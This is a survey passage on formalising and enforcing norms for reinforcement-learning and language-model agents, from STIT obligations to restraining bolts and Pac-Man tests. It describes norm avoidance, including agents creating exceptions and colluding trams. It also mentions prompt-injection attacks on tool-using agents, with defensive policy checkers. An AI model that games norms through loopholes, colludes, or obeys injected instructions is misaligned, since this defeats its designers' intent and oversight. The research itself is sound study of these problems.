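To check whether an agent is obliged to ensure φ, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's program computes the optimal first actions, removes all others from the model, and tests whether φ is true. The agent's later choices stay open, so if φ requires a probability of at least 0.9, that bound must hold whatever the agent does afterwards. A robot that needs several steps to deliver the medicine may therefore fail the test. The strategic ought in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* avoids this problem by assuming that the agent follows an optimal policy throughout.

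A designer may also want to discover obligations that nobody thought to check for. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas imagine a nurse robot whose reward unexpectedly obliges it to speed away after helping a patient. But even short formulas can yield more than 100,000 obligations, and most are trivial. One that their program generated at random concerned the probability that the agent stays inside a wall until it falls off a cliff, although the agent can never enter the wall.

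Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore trained a program to predict which obligations a person would find interesting. Four graduate students first rated ten random obligations from 0 to 100, then one new suggestion in each of 20 rounds. In the final test, the program's ten suggestions averaged 66, while ten random obligations averaged 13. The program's predictions correlated well with the ratings overall (r = 0.77), but hardly at all among its own suggestions (r = 0.16). It had learned to avoid trivial obligations, but not to tell which of the others would interest people most. The test world, a grid with a cliff and a goal, also had no ethical content, as the researchers acknowledge.

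Abbas, Shea-Blymyer and Shrestha (2024) report tests of the strategic version in *Adapting to Ethical and Social Norms in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Checking an obligation took 21 to 25 seconds in the seven cases they list for a model of a cart balancing a pole, which had 50,000 states and over three million transitions.

Their other main example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital on a windy day. Being at the hospital earns 10 points and every other location costs 1, so the optimal policy takes the shortest route. The designers also want a probability of at least 0.75 that the drone never enters a playground, which requires a route almost twice as long. Abbas and colleagues adjust the policy in small steps in two ways:

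- If each step improves reward and safety together, the probability of avoiding the playground rises to almost 1, but the expected reward falls from 142 to below 110.
- If the steps improve safety until the drone reaches the threshold, then reward, and so on in turn, the expected reward is almost 120. The probability oscillates around 0.75, so the designer has to stop at a policy that meets the threshold.

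The changes take about 90 seconds, which Abbas and colleagues think is fast enough for adapting a policy while the agent is in use.

The duty to avoid the playground does not come from the drone's reward. If the optimal policy enters the playground too often, by definition the drone has no expected ought to avoid it. An agent that acts optimally also never violates an obligation derived from its own reward. Designers can therefore use the check to find out whether the reward agrees with norms they already have. The new policy follows those norms and receives less reward as a result.

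A reward function is more helpful after a violation, because it gives values even to states that the agent should never have entered. The agent therefore always has a best way to continue, and so it has a contrary-to-duty obligation. Abbas and colleagues check one such obligation by forcing the drone to move north, contrary to its duty to reach a checkpoint, and verifying that it then ought to return to the start with a probability of at least 0.6.

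### Maximizing reward under a norm

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, separate the agent's mission from its norms. Their home-care robot earns reward for quickly reminding a person to take medication, helping with the shower and making breakfast. People expect the shower first, then breakfast, then medication, except on fasting days, but the quickest order may be different. Balancing all this in one reward is difficult, so Makarova and Abbas use the reward for the mission alone and express the norm as a constraint, P≥λ(φ U ψ), which requires that, with probability at least λ, φ holds until ψ does. They then seek the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy the constraint from the start state.

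Their algorithm improves a policy one state at a time:

1. Find a policy that satisfies the constraint by maximizing the probability of φ U ψ.
2. For each state s, compute x(s), the probability of φ U ψ under the current policy.
3. For each action a in s, compute Y(s, a), the average of x over the states to which a may lead, weighted by their probabilities.
4. Allow only actions for which Y(s, a) is at least λ. If φ U ψ is impossible from s, allow every action.
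5. Switch to the allowed action with the highest expected reward if this improves on the current one.
6. Repeat until no state's action changes.

Makarova and Abbas present a theorem that the algorithm ends with a policy that satisfies the constraint and is a *local* optimum, meaning that no permissible change in a single state would increase the reward. They argue that every switch preserves the constraint and increases the reward, and that there are only finitely many policies. A better policy may still exist, but reaching it would require changes in several states at once. A variant of the algorithm picks a random allowed action with probability ε to escape local optima.

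They tested the algorithm on two models small enough for a computer to try every policy.

| Model | Constraint | Highest possible reward | Result without random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| four states | reach a target, probability at least 0.4 | 71.05 | 71.05 |
| four states | reach a target while avoiding another state, at least 0.56 | 69.98 | 69.98 |
| six states | reach a target, at least 0.3 | 78.71 | 26.03 |
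| six states | reach a goal without entering a hazard, at least 0.85 | 168.42 | a local optimum only |

In the third test, the algorithm achieved only a third of the possible reward. In the fourth, random choices helped, but even the best setting (ε = 0.4) reached the global optimum in only 42 of 100 runs. At that rate, ten independent runs would have a more than 99% chance of finding it at least once. But the rate may be much lower in a large model, where nobody could try every policy to measure it.

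Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, find a global optimum for a related problem using mixed integer linear programming, which optimizes over whole-number and continuous variables together. Their method requires the agent to satisfy an LTL formula with probability one, which may be impossible for a drone in the wind.

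### Does the algorithm enforce the stated constraint?

The constraint concerns only the start state, but step 4 applies the threshold in every state from which φ U ψ is possible, which can be too strict. Suppose a robot must deliver a medicine with a probability of at least 0.5. Half the time it reaches a corridor from which it is certain to deliver. Otherwise it reaches a second corridor, where it can either deliver at once or get more reward by doing another job first, but doing the job reduces the chance of delivery to 0.2. If it does the job, the overall probability of delivery is 0.6, which satisfies the constraint. The algorithm still forbids the job because 0.2 is less than 0.5.

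The same test can also be too lenient. Suppose that half the time the robot gets stuck in a broken lift and cannot deliver. Otherwise it reaches the second corridor, where doing the other job now reduces the chance of delivery to 0.5. Delivering at once gives an overall probability of 0.5, which is just enough to satisfy the constraint. But the algorithm also allows the other job, even though this reduces the overall probability to 0.25.

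| What happens the other half of the time | Chance of delivery after the other job | Overall probability | Stated constraint | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delivery is certain | 0.2 | 0.6 | satisfied | forbids the job |
| delivery is impossible | 0.5 | 0.25 | violated | allows the job |

The second row is a counterexample to the theorem, whose proof assumes that a switch allowed in one state preserves the constraint at the start. Loops cause a similar problem. If the robot can earn a reward by waiting in the corridor, waiting once does not reduce the chance of delivery, so the algorithm allows it. But if the robot always waits there, it never delivers. A simple fix for both problems is to recompute the probability at the start after each proposed switch and reject the switch if the result is below λ. This also makes the algorithm no stricter than the constraint.

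There may still be reasons to want a threshold at every state. An unconstrained decision process has a policy that is best from every state, but a constrained one may not. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a two-state example in which the best policy depends on where the agent starts. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) discusses an example by Moshe Haviv in which an agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states. Half the time, the agent enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where the higher-reward option puts it in bad states 10% of the time. Taking that option would bring the average, measured from the start, to 15%, so the agent must reject it. Once the agent is at y, however, it can no longer enter the other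 region, and it seems odd that this region should still restrict its choice.

Chong and colleagues show that the original plan remains optimal at y if the limit there is 5% instead of 12.5%, because the risk of entering the other region has used up part of the allowance. They accept Haviv's complaint as reasonable. STIT logics are similar in that an agent's duties at a moment depend only on histories that are still possible.

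The right constraint depends on what the threshold is for. Makarova and Abbas say thresholds often come from engineering studies of failure rates. A limit on failures across all runs should apply at the start. If each patient is entitled to a certain chance of getting the medicine, the threshold should apply separately wherever the robot can still affect that patient's chance.

### Bad rewards and missing rewards

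If a designer mistakenly gives the robot 12 points for staying, the logic implies that it ought to stay even when the nurse is certain to hold the door. Nothing in the logic identifies this as a mistake. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas can reply that their method is meant to find such results, because an unexpected "obligation" shows the designer that the reward needs correcting. The reply is convincing, but it means that ⊙ₑ[i]φ describes what the reward favors, not what the robot ought to do in the ordinary sense. The formula also doesn't describe what a badly trained robot will do, so a designer must check the learned policy separately.

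Another objection is that some norms may not correspond to any reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no suitable reward function of the standard kind, which depends only on the current step. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024), a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the car maximizes its average reward over an endless run, visiting once and then staying away earns the same average as never visiting, so no reward of this kind can favor the right behavior.

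The problem disappears if the reward can depend on a small memory. It is enough to add a counter with the values "never", "once" and "more than once", and to give a reward of 1 at every step where the counter is at "once". *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that a finite memory suffices for every LTL formula if the agent maximizes average reward. No such general translation exists for discounted rewards, which Expected Act Utilitarianism uses. But a STIT model can give a history any value, so the logic could be adapted to use average reward.

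Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, add two kinds of task that are hard to express as a reward. For "maximize one reward, provided that another reaches a threshold", there is generally no single step-by-step reward that ranks all policies correctly. For "always be *able* to return to the start", there is such a reward in each environment, but no single reward works in all of them. A robot trained on this second task in a simulator might therefore need a new reward when used in a real hospital.

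However, the expected ought depends only on the optimal policies, so it doesn't require ranking all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate note that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some reward makes that policy optimal. One can reward the agent for doing what the policy prescribes. But anyone who writes that reward must already know what the agent ought to do.

The theorem in Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, limits what an agent can learn about its environment. If no fixed number of steps can settle whether a formula is true, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after finitely many trials. For example, an agent may have to find out which of two actions eventually leads to a goal. If each action has an effect only once in a million attempts, a thousand trials will probably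 reveal nothing. Makarova and Abbas cite the paper for the claim that rewards cannot capture LTL requirements, but the theorem does not limit which norms a reward can represent.

### The circle between "best" and "obligatory"

Makarova and Abbas themselves raise the deepest objection. STIT logics derive obligations from the values of histories. If a norm has no step-by-step reward, somebody has to assign values to whole histories, and the natural criterion for doing so is a logical formula that specifies which histories are acceptable. The logic then derives the obligation from values that were assigned using that same obligation, so the values seem unnecessary.

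They also suggest that each norm has its own implicit reward, and that satisfying the norm means acting optimally by that reward. This does not follow from the definition of the expected ought, which requires every optimal choice to satisfy the norm but allows other choices to satisfy it too. For some norms with a probability threshold, no such reward exists. Suppose one action is certain to deliver the medicine, another never delivers it, and a third tosses a fair coin to choose between them. The first and third satisfy "deliver with a probability of at least 0.5". If both are optimal, they have the same expected value. But the value of the coin toss is the average of the other two values, so the action that never delivers must also be optimal, even though it violates the norm.

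One response to the circle is to drop values and mark choices as ideal directly, as van Berkel and Lyon do. Makarova and Abbas mention this option, and their algorithm already works similarly because it uses the norm as a constraint and never computes the implicit reward. A reward with memory solves a technical problem, but deriving obligations from it is still circular because its designer constructs it from the norm.

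The derivation avoids this circle when the values can be estimated without knowing the obligation. In the delivery example, the values 10, 4 and 0 can represent how well the patient and the ward do. The result that the robot ought to fetch when p is above 0.4 is then new information. In the cyclists' case, the values only counted who obeyed the law, so a designer learns nothing new by deriving the duty to keep left from them.

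## How can a learning agent be trained to keep norms?

A designer who already knows which norms an agent should keep still has to get the agent to keep them. Researchers have tried three main methods: blocking forbidden actions, training the agent to maximize the probability that a logical formula comes true, and changing the reward so that violations lower it.

Many of the tests use a simple game in which a merchant gathers wood and ore and carries them across a map to a market. In some areas bandits attack, and the merchant can fight, try to flee, or negotiate by giving up its goods. Fighting earns the highest reward. A set of norms called "pacifist" requires the merchant to stay out of dangerous areas and to negotiate if bandits attack it in one.

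### Blocking forbidden actions

A *shield* is a program that stops an agent from taking unsafe actions. The designer writes a safety rule in temporal logic, such as G¬"in danger", and builds a simplified model of the environment (Neufeld 2023, *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*). A program uses this model to compute how likely each action in each state is to lead to a breach of the rule. The shield blocks any action for which this probability is too high. It can either offer the agent only the safe actions or replace the agent's choice when it is unsafe.

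This works for rules that the agent can always keep, but many norms are contrary-to-duty obligations, which specify what to do after a violation. Written as one formula, the pacifist norms are G¬"in danger" ∧ G("attacked in danger" → "negotiates"). *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan) notes that the main duty makes the contrary-to-duty obligation redundant in such a formula. A merchant that is never in danger satisfies the second half automatically. Once it is in danger, the whole formula is false whether it negotiates or fights.

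The *normative supervisor* replaces the formula with a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, describes what it does in each state:

1. It translates the norms and the facts about the state into rules.
2. The theorem prover derives which actions are forbidden.
3. The supervisor removes those actions, and the trained agent takes the most valuable one left.
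4. If every action is forbidden, the supervisor keeps only those that conflict with the fewest rules.

The supervisor can therefore handle contrary-to-duty obligations. It can also use rules about what counts as what, for example that unloading goods during an attack counts as negotiating.

The supervisor's weakness is that the agent learned its task without the norms. In Neufeld's example, a self-driving car plans a route along a private road it may not enter. The supervisor stops the car at the entrance, and it has to turn round. If the street leading there is one-way, the car must break a rule, although a different route would have broken none. When researchers tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man, all the remaining violations occurred in deadlocks like this.

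*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) therefore uses the same theorem prover during training, to penalize actions instead of blocking them. The penalties go into a separate score. If the agent always improves this score before considering its ordinary reward, the size of the penalty makes no difference. The car can now learn to avoid the private road from the start.

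But the penalty was the same for breaking one rule or several. When the pacifist merchant trained this way had to cross a dangerous area, it had already broken one rule, so it fought the bandits to keep its goods. Neufeld solved this by counting the broken rules and using the count to break ties. Running a theorem prover at every step of training is slow, so Neufeld also proposed computing the counts beforehand and storing them in a table.

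### Maximizing the probability that a formula holds

Other researchers train the agent to maximize the probability of satisfying a temporal-logic formula. Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz adapted this method to norms in 2018. They give each norm a formula and a weight, so the agent can give up the less important norm when norms conflict.

The method gives guarantees about probability, but it requires a model of the decision process in advance, including the probability of each action's possible outcomes. Constrained policy improvement, which keeps such a probability above a threshold, requires the same information. The first method therefore suits a robot in a well-understood warehouse better than one that has to learn by trial and error how a ward works. Neufeld adds that Kasenberg and Scheutz's approach has no natural way to express permissions that create exceptions, or rules about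 what counts as what.

### The normative restraining bolt

Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the *restraining bolt* in 2019 and named it after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. It gives an agent extra reward for satisfying temporal-logic formulas, and needs no model of the environment. Neufeld and colleagues turned the idea around. Their *normative* restraining bolt uses formulas that describe violations, and subtracts a penalty when one becomes true. For the hospital robot's duty to deliver medicine before noon, it works like this:

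1. **Violation specification.** The designer writes a formula that is true if an order arrives and noon comes before the delivery.
2. **Automaton.** A program translates the formula into a small machine that reads the run step by step. It starts in the state "no open order". An order that arrives before noon moves it to "open order", from which a delivery takes it back. If noon comes first, it moves to "violated".
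3. **Enlarged state space.** The robot's location does not reveal whether an order is open, but a policy may use only the current state. The bolt therefore pairs each state of the decision process with a state of the automaton. "In the corridor with an open order" and "in the corridor with no open order" become different states, in which the robot can learn to act differently.
4. **Penalty.** At each step, the robot receives its ordinary reward, minus a penalty rᵢ for every norm i whose automaton has just reached "violated".
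5. **Reset.** The automaton then returns to its initial state or, for a maintenance duty, to the state it was in just before the violation, so that it can register further violations.

Any ordinary learning algorithm can then find a policy for the enlarged process. The enlargement can increase the computation needed, since ten norms with two automaton states each may multiply the number of states by 1,024.

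Neufeld and colleagues forced the pacifist merchant to cross one dangerous area and then let it choose whether to enter another. With the reset, it negotiated in the first area and avoided the second. Without the reset, it would have entered the second area too, because after the first violation it would have faced the same punishment whether or not it did.

An exception to a norm needs its own formula, with a reward that cancels the penalty. In another test, the merchant lost 100 points for taking wood from a tree but got them back if it was carrying no wood, and it took wood exactly once.

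### Why not reward compliance?

A conditional norm is satisfied whenever its condition is not met. "Do not take wood from trees" holds at every step where there is no tree, so a bolt that rewards compliance rewards the agent at each of those steps, whatever it does. In their experiments, Neufeld and colleagues saw agents go round in circles to collect these rewards.

They illustrate the problem with a merchant in a dangerous area. The merchant can either fight its way out and finish its journey in about ten steps, or make 15 futile attempts to escape before the game ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, they calculate that the reward for compliance must be above 103.1 per step to stop the merchant from taking wood and below 60.0 to stop it from staying with the bandits, so no reward meets both conditions.

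The figure of 103.1 is based on the assumption that the merchant loses only one reward by taking wood. In the original bolt, "never take wood" stays false once the merchant has broken it, so the merchant loses all later rewards too, and any reward above 22.0 would be enough to deter it. The conclusion still holds after this correction, but narrowly. With a reward above 21.6, the merchant gains by making one more pointless attempt to escape before moving on, so any reward large enough to protect the trees also makes it delay.

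Penalties for violations remove this incentive because a step without a violation adds nothing. They can still prolong a run if the agent cannot finish without a violation. When the merchant's only norm was to avoid danger, it circled near its home until time ran out, because the way to the market led through a dangerous area. The merchant was complying with that norm, and the designer had left out the norm that would have made it leave.

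### Calculating the penalties

Neufeld and colleagues first chose the penalties by trial and error. For the pacifist merchant, they used 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to negotiate. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* replaces this with a calculation. It treats each norm as a separate objective, and the agent learns how many violations of that norm to expect after each action. The agent then multiplies each norm's expected violations by the norm's weight, subtracts the results from the action's expected reward, and chooses the action with the highest total.

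The designer ranks the norms, and the weights are computed from this ranking. An algorithm first computes the policies that are best for some combination of weights. It picks the one with the fewest expected violations of the top norm, breaking ties by the next norm, and so on, with the ordinary reward last. A linear program then finds the smallest weights that make this policy the best one.

If some policy is best for every norm at once, a theorem guarantees that it minimizes the expected number of violations of each norm. If norms conflict, the computed weights ensure that the agent follows the ranking. Later violations are discounted, so with a discount factor of 0.9, two violations seven steps from now count for slightly less than one violation now (0.96 against 1). A designer who cares about the undiscounted total should keep the factor close to 1.

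In the main test, the merchant's most important duty was to reach the market before sundown, and its second most important was to avoid danger. The algorithm gave lateness a weight of 15.5 and danger a weight of 57.5. The merchant crossed the first dangerous area, which lay on the only route, but avoided the second, even though the path through it offered more goods.

The less important norm thus has the larger weight. This can happen because a weight only has to exceed what the agent would gain from a violation, and the merchant is rewarded for reaching the market anyway. Nobody can infer the priorities from the weights, so an auditor would also need to see the ranking.

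Keeping the objectives separate also makes it easy to suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero. In one test, taking wood was permitted only after 15 steps, and the merchant passed the first tree and took wood from the second. However, the stored values are still calculated as if the agent will follow its old policy afterwards, so the new behaviour may not be the best possible under the changed norms.

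The main drawback is that computing the weights takes a lot of time and memory. For two norms on a small map, it took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

### Pac-Man and the car in the garage

In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues applied the bolt to agents that use neural networks, which can handle far more states than a table of values can. They used Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. After eating a power pellet, the player can briefly eat the ghosts for 200 points each.

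Calculating the weights was no longer feasible, so they searched for good ones by training agents with 100 different combinations for each set of norms. They also gave up strict priority. If a self-driving car gave avoiding collisions strict priority over taking its passengers where they want to go, it would never leave the garage, because there is always some chance of a collision outside.

Their alternative scores each policy by adding up its reward and its compliance with each norm, weighting each rank b times as much as the rank below. A very large b restores strict priority. In one set of norms, Pac-Man must eat a ghost early in the game and, less importantly, must not eat orange ghosts. With b = 10, the value they used, failing to eat a ghost early counts as much as eating 20 orange ghosts. Raising b made this failure only slightly less common, while the number of orange ghosts eaten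 rose sharply.

The argument against strict priority is convincing wherever risk is unavoidable. But without strict priority, somebody has to decide how many lesser violations are worth one serious one. Letting a car drive at all implies such a number for collisions, though people may be reluctant to name it.

For the final test, Neufeld and colleagues trained 20 policies for each of six sets of norms and ran each policy for 10,000 games. They compared two learning algorithms, DQN, which estimates the value of each action, and PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. A "missed meal" in the table means Pac-Man reached 100 points without eating a ghost.

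| Norms | Average per game, DQN | Average per game, PPO | Games won (DQN, PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.71 ghosts eaten | 3.64 ghosts eaten | 84%, 85% |
| eat no ghosts | 0.009 ghosts | 0.005 ghosts | 93%, 89% |
| eat no ghosts except blue ones | 0.05 orange ghosts | 0.02 orange ghosts | 90%, 88% |
| eat a ghost before reaching 100 points | 0.12 missed meals | 0.06 missed meals | 82%, 83% |
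| eat no ghosts, but eat one before 100 points | 0.41 missed meals, 0.09 ghosts | 0.04 missed meals, 1.03 ghosts | 18%, 82% |
| the same, with blue ghosts allowed | 0.17 missed meals, 0.21 orange ghosts | 0.05 missed meals, 0.40 orange ghosts | 89%, 86% |
| eat no ghosts, but eat one before 100 points, and stop for a turn after eating | 0.12 missed meals, 0.86 ghosts, no failures to stop | 0.03 missed meals, 1.10 ghosts, 0.003 failures to stop | 77%, 90% |

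The simple ban worked very well. The agents scored over 600 fewer points a game, mostly because they gave up the bonus for eating ghosts, but they won more often.

The results were mixed when norms conflicted. If Pac-Man must eat a ghost early but should eat none, the best it can do is eat exactly one. PPO came close to this. DQN usually obeyed the ban, which was the less important norm, and lost most of its games. Allowing Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts removes the conflict, since eating one early satisfies both norms, but both algorithms still broke both norms fairly often. With a different set of weights, DQN's figures fell to 0.08 for failing to eat a ghost early and 0.05 for eating orange ghosts, so the search for weights caused part of the problem.

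Earlier agents under the normative supervisor averaged 0.02 to 0.04 violations of the simple ban, in a larger maze where ghosts are easier to avoid. The bolt does somewhat better and doesn't need a theorem prover.

Pac-Man leaves out much of what makes norms hard to keep in a hospital. The bolt receives exact information from the game about when the agent has eaten a ghost and which colour it was. A robot would have to recognise violations from its sensors, and every mistake would mean an undeserved penalty or a missed one. Neufeld and colleagues also trained agents on images of the screen, but the automata still received perfect information from the game. These agents broke the simple ban even less often, 0.0009 times per game. Training failed for all the sets of norms that combined the early meal with a ban, because the penalty for a missed meal comes too long after the missed opportunity.

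The agents also broke norms during training, which took as many as 20 million steps. This harmed nobody in a game, but a hospital could allow it only in a simulator. The ghosts wander at random, whereas patients and nurses change their behaviour in response to a robot. No set contained more than three norms. Even the agents trained on images broke the simple ban about once in every 1,100 games, which might be too often if the norm concerned medication.

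### Escaping a norm through its exceptions

An agent may also comply with every norm as written and still defeat a norm's purpose. Alcaraz (2026) calls this *norm avoidance* in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some people adopted dogs because dog owners were allowed to go out for walks. A tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is late can make itself late by waiting at a stop for more passengers, and then speed. If Pac-Man may eat orange ghosts only in self-defence, meaning when it is next to one, it has a reason to move next to them.

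Alcaraz distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a badly designed reward and does its task poorly. The tram does its task well, but in a way the designer meant to rule out. Restraining bolts with exceptions can have the same problem. The merchant that may take wood only when it carries none could drop its wood and take more. It lacks a reason to do this only because the game happens to punish unloading outside the market.

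The proposed definition concerns an agent that does what a norm would forbid if an exception did not apply. One excuse is that something outside the agent's control created the exception and the agent has no compliant way to reach its goal, as when a roadblock forces a car onto the pavement. The other is that the agent created the exception while pursuing another legitimate goal that it could not have reached otherwise. As printed, the definition requires both excuses, but in Alcaraz's examples, either is enough.

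Alcaraz applies this to a learning agent by holding it responsible for an exception if it took an action that made the exception more likely than some available alternative would have. Under the simplest remedy, the agent first minimizes violations, then minimizes its use of exceptions for which it is responsible, and only then maximizes reward. The tram leaves on time because the extra passengers count only as reward.

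A fuller version also ranks reaching goals, and avoiding exceptions in general, above reward, but it allows exceptions that arise while the agent pursues another goal. Suppose a household may buy energy from the national grid only if it has used less than its optimal share of a common pool. If it uses less because it gives some energy to its neighbours, and helping them is one of its goals, it may then buy from the grid.

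Alcaraz tested the remedies on six small cases. An agent that only maximized reward behaved correctly in one, an agent with the simplest remedy in four, and an agent with the fullest remedy in all six. Alcaraz built the cases by combining the factors in the definition, so the perfect score confirms that the ranking implements the definition, but not that the definition covers every loophole. Each goal on the designer's list can also excuse an exception, so if "own a dog" is on the list, the agent can use the lockdown loophole again.

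None of the six cases involves chance. When chance does play a part, minimizing violations before anything else would keep the tram in its depot, like the car in its garage, unless the ranking tolerates small risks, which Alcaraz suggests as an option. Alcaraz also acknowledges that no existing method is guaranteed to prevent norm avoidance, and that agents could cooperate to create exceptions for each other. For example, two trams could take turns blocking the line, so that each was late through no fault of its own and therefore allowed to speed.

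## How are the duties of robots and software agents specified in practice?

Before a designer can train an agent to follow norms or stop it from breaking them, someone has to write the norms in a form that a program can use. Designers of robots, vehicles and software agents have used different parts of the theory to do this.

### Robots that must prove their actions permissible

In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) set out their 2005 proposal that a robot may perform an action only if the action can be proved permissible in a deontic logic that people have selected. If the theorem prover cannot settle a case, the robot stops and waits for its human overseers. Their example uses Horty's logic, in Murakami's axiomatization.

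The example is set in an intensive care unit in 2020, then still in the future. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support, and R2 looks after one in severe pain who needs a very expensive drug. R1 could switch off the life support to obtain organs for five other people. R2 could delay the drug to save money. The overseers compare four ethical codes by checking whether they can prove from each code that both patients get proper care, which is the best outcome.

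| Code | R1's duty | R2's duty | Best outcome provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | switch off life support | none | no |
| J* | switch off life support | delay the drug | no |
| O | none | not delay the drug | no |
| O* | not switch off life support | not delay the drug | yes |

The proof for O* needs one more premise, that the robots fulfil all "stringent" obligations. An obligation is stringent if the robot ought to see to it that it has that obligation. Bringsjord and colleagues think of these as unusually demanding duties, but in Horty's logic every duty is stringent, because whether an agent has a duty at a moment is settled, and an agent ought to see to whatever is settled. So the premise assumes that the robots do everything they ought to do. This assumption is not a theorem, because an agent can always make a choice that is not optimal. The proof therefore supports choosing O* for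 robots that fulfil their obligations, and the control program has to ensure that they do.

The example keeps Horty's operator but not his way of deriving duties. The codes state what each robot ought to do, and the outcomes have labels such as "very bad" instead of values, so that the method does not favour utilitarianism. Bringsjord and colleagues concede that their approach does not yet handle contrary-to-duty obligations, which a robot would need whenever a human colleague failed in a duty. They advise against using robots in life-or-death situations if nobody can state the governing principles in plain language.

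### Rules of the road

In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) applied the dominance ought to self-driving cars, a year before they replaced dominance with expected value. They formalized four of the six rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a proposal by Intel's Mobileye division for how such cars should avoid collisions. They left out the other two rules because they were too vague. One of these is to be careful where visibility is limited.

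The first rule is "Do not hit someone from behind." It has two possible translations:

- ⊙[car]¬"rear-end collision": the car ought to ensure that it does not hit the car ahead.
- ⊙[car]¬"the car deliberatively sees to a rear-end collision": the car ought to refrain from causing one.

Since "ought" implies "can", the first duty lapses once a collision is unavoidable. It also lapses if the rule covers a long drive, because no present choice guarantees a whole drive without collisions. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write that the car would then violate the rule repeatedly, but by their definition it would not have the duty. The second duty still applies but is easy to meet. A car that follows too closely at high speed does not *guarantee* a crash, so it counts as refraining, like the gunman whose bullet might have missed. A duty to keep enough distance to stop would be more useful than either.

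Another rule is that right-of-way is given, not taken. Let p mean that the car proceeds and g that the others have given way to it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first consider a duty not to proceed without g, but reject it because a car may skid on a wet road. A skidding car cannot avoid proceeding, so the rule could be satisfied only if the others gave way, and the car would have a duty to make them do so. They replace the rule with ⊙[car]G(¬g → ¬p), but ¬g → ¬p is equivalent to g ∨ ¬p, so the same argument applies. The principle that "ought" implies "can" again prevents the absurd duty instead. If the car cannot make the others give way, the whole duty lapses during the skid, in both versions.

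Traffic would stop if nobody ever gave way, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add a duty for all the cars as a group to see to it that somebody has the right-of-way. As with the two buttons, the group's duty does not determine what each member ought to do. Four cars at a crossing can all wait, each obeying the ban on taking the right-of-way, and they need a convention about who goes first to start moving.

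RSS also permits some assertive driving, so a car changing lanes need not wait for a perfect gap. In the logic, permission is the absence of a contrary duty. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas take this to mean that the car *can* do the permitted thing without violating a duty, which is too strong. In the delivery example, the robot has no duty to prevent the delivery, so by the logic's definition it is permitted to see to the delivery, even though it cannot do so.

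The formalization supports a criticism of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which makes a car responsible only for its own collisions. The rules would allow a car to bring about a crash between two others, for example by braking repeatedly. The criticism is fair, but the formal argument covers only crashes that the car makes unavoidable. It therefore usually doesn't cover the braking example, because the drivers behind can usually still react.

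Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also ask whether duties last from one step to the next. They prove that if a car ought to ensure φ at the next step and makes an optimal choice, it still ought to ensure φ when that step comes. But the choice has already settled φ by then, so the remaining duty is empty. If the choice was not optimal, the duty may disappear.

Their program checks whether a car's controller has a given duty, not whether the controller fulfils it. The designer describes the controller as an automaton with a value on each transition. Like their later program for expected value, this one finds the optimal first actions and tests whether all of them guarantee φ. To find them, it computes the best and worst total value that can follow each action, and discards an action if its best value is lower than another action's worst value.

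They demonstrated it on a controller for motorway driving. The rule for discarding actions misses some duties that follow from Horty's definition. In the altered gambling example, the best result of gambling equals the value of keeping the stake, so the program does not discard gambling and misses the duty not to gamble. Horty's definition also requires holding the other agents' choices fixed, which the program does not do.

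### Permissions that carry a duty

Agents built on language models act by calling tools, which are programs that send emails, make payments or change files. Several systems from 2026 place a checking program between the model and its tools, so that enforcing the rules does not depend on how the model interprets them.

The simplest policies only allow or deny a call. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues write such policies in Datalog, a database query language (*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026). One of their rules denies an outgoing email if both untrusted text and secret data may have influenced it, and another denies a protected call that has no approval. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the text an agent reads, they report that their approach is about as secure as methods that track the flow of information and lets the agent complete more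 tasks. Rules like these can require something to happen before an action but not after it.

In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026), a permission can carry an obligation. For example, an agent may install software on a company's computers but must then notify the chief information security officer. In the notation of dynamic deontic logic, this is P(install) ∧ [install]O(notify). When the agent tries to install software, the checking program looks up the permission, allows the call and adds the text of the obligation to the result the agent receives. Another component records the obligation with a deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses the deadline. A policy can also waive an obligation. For example, a payments agent must file a report with the US authorities within 15 days unless the other party belongs to an exempt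 class.

Joshi and colleagues measured only decision time, which was under 10 milliseconds. They did not test whether agents go on to notify anyone. They leave open what should count as proof of fulfilment, but suggest a signed receipt from the officer's own system.

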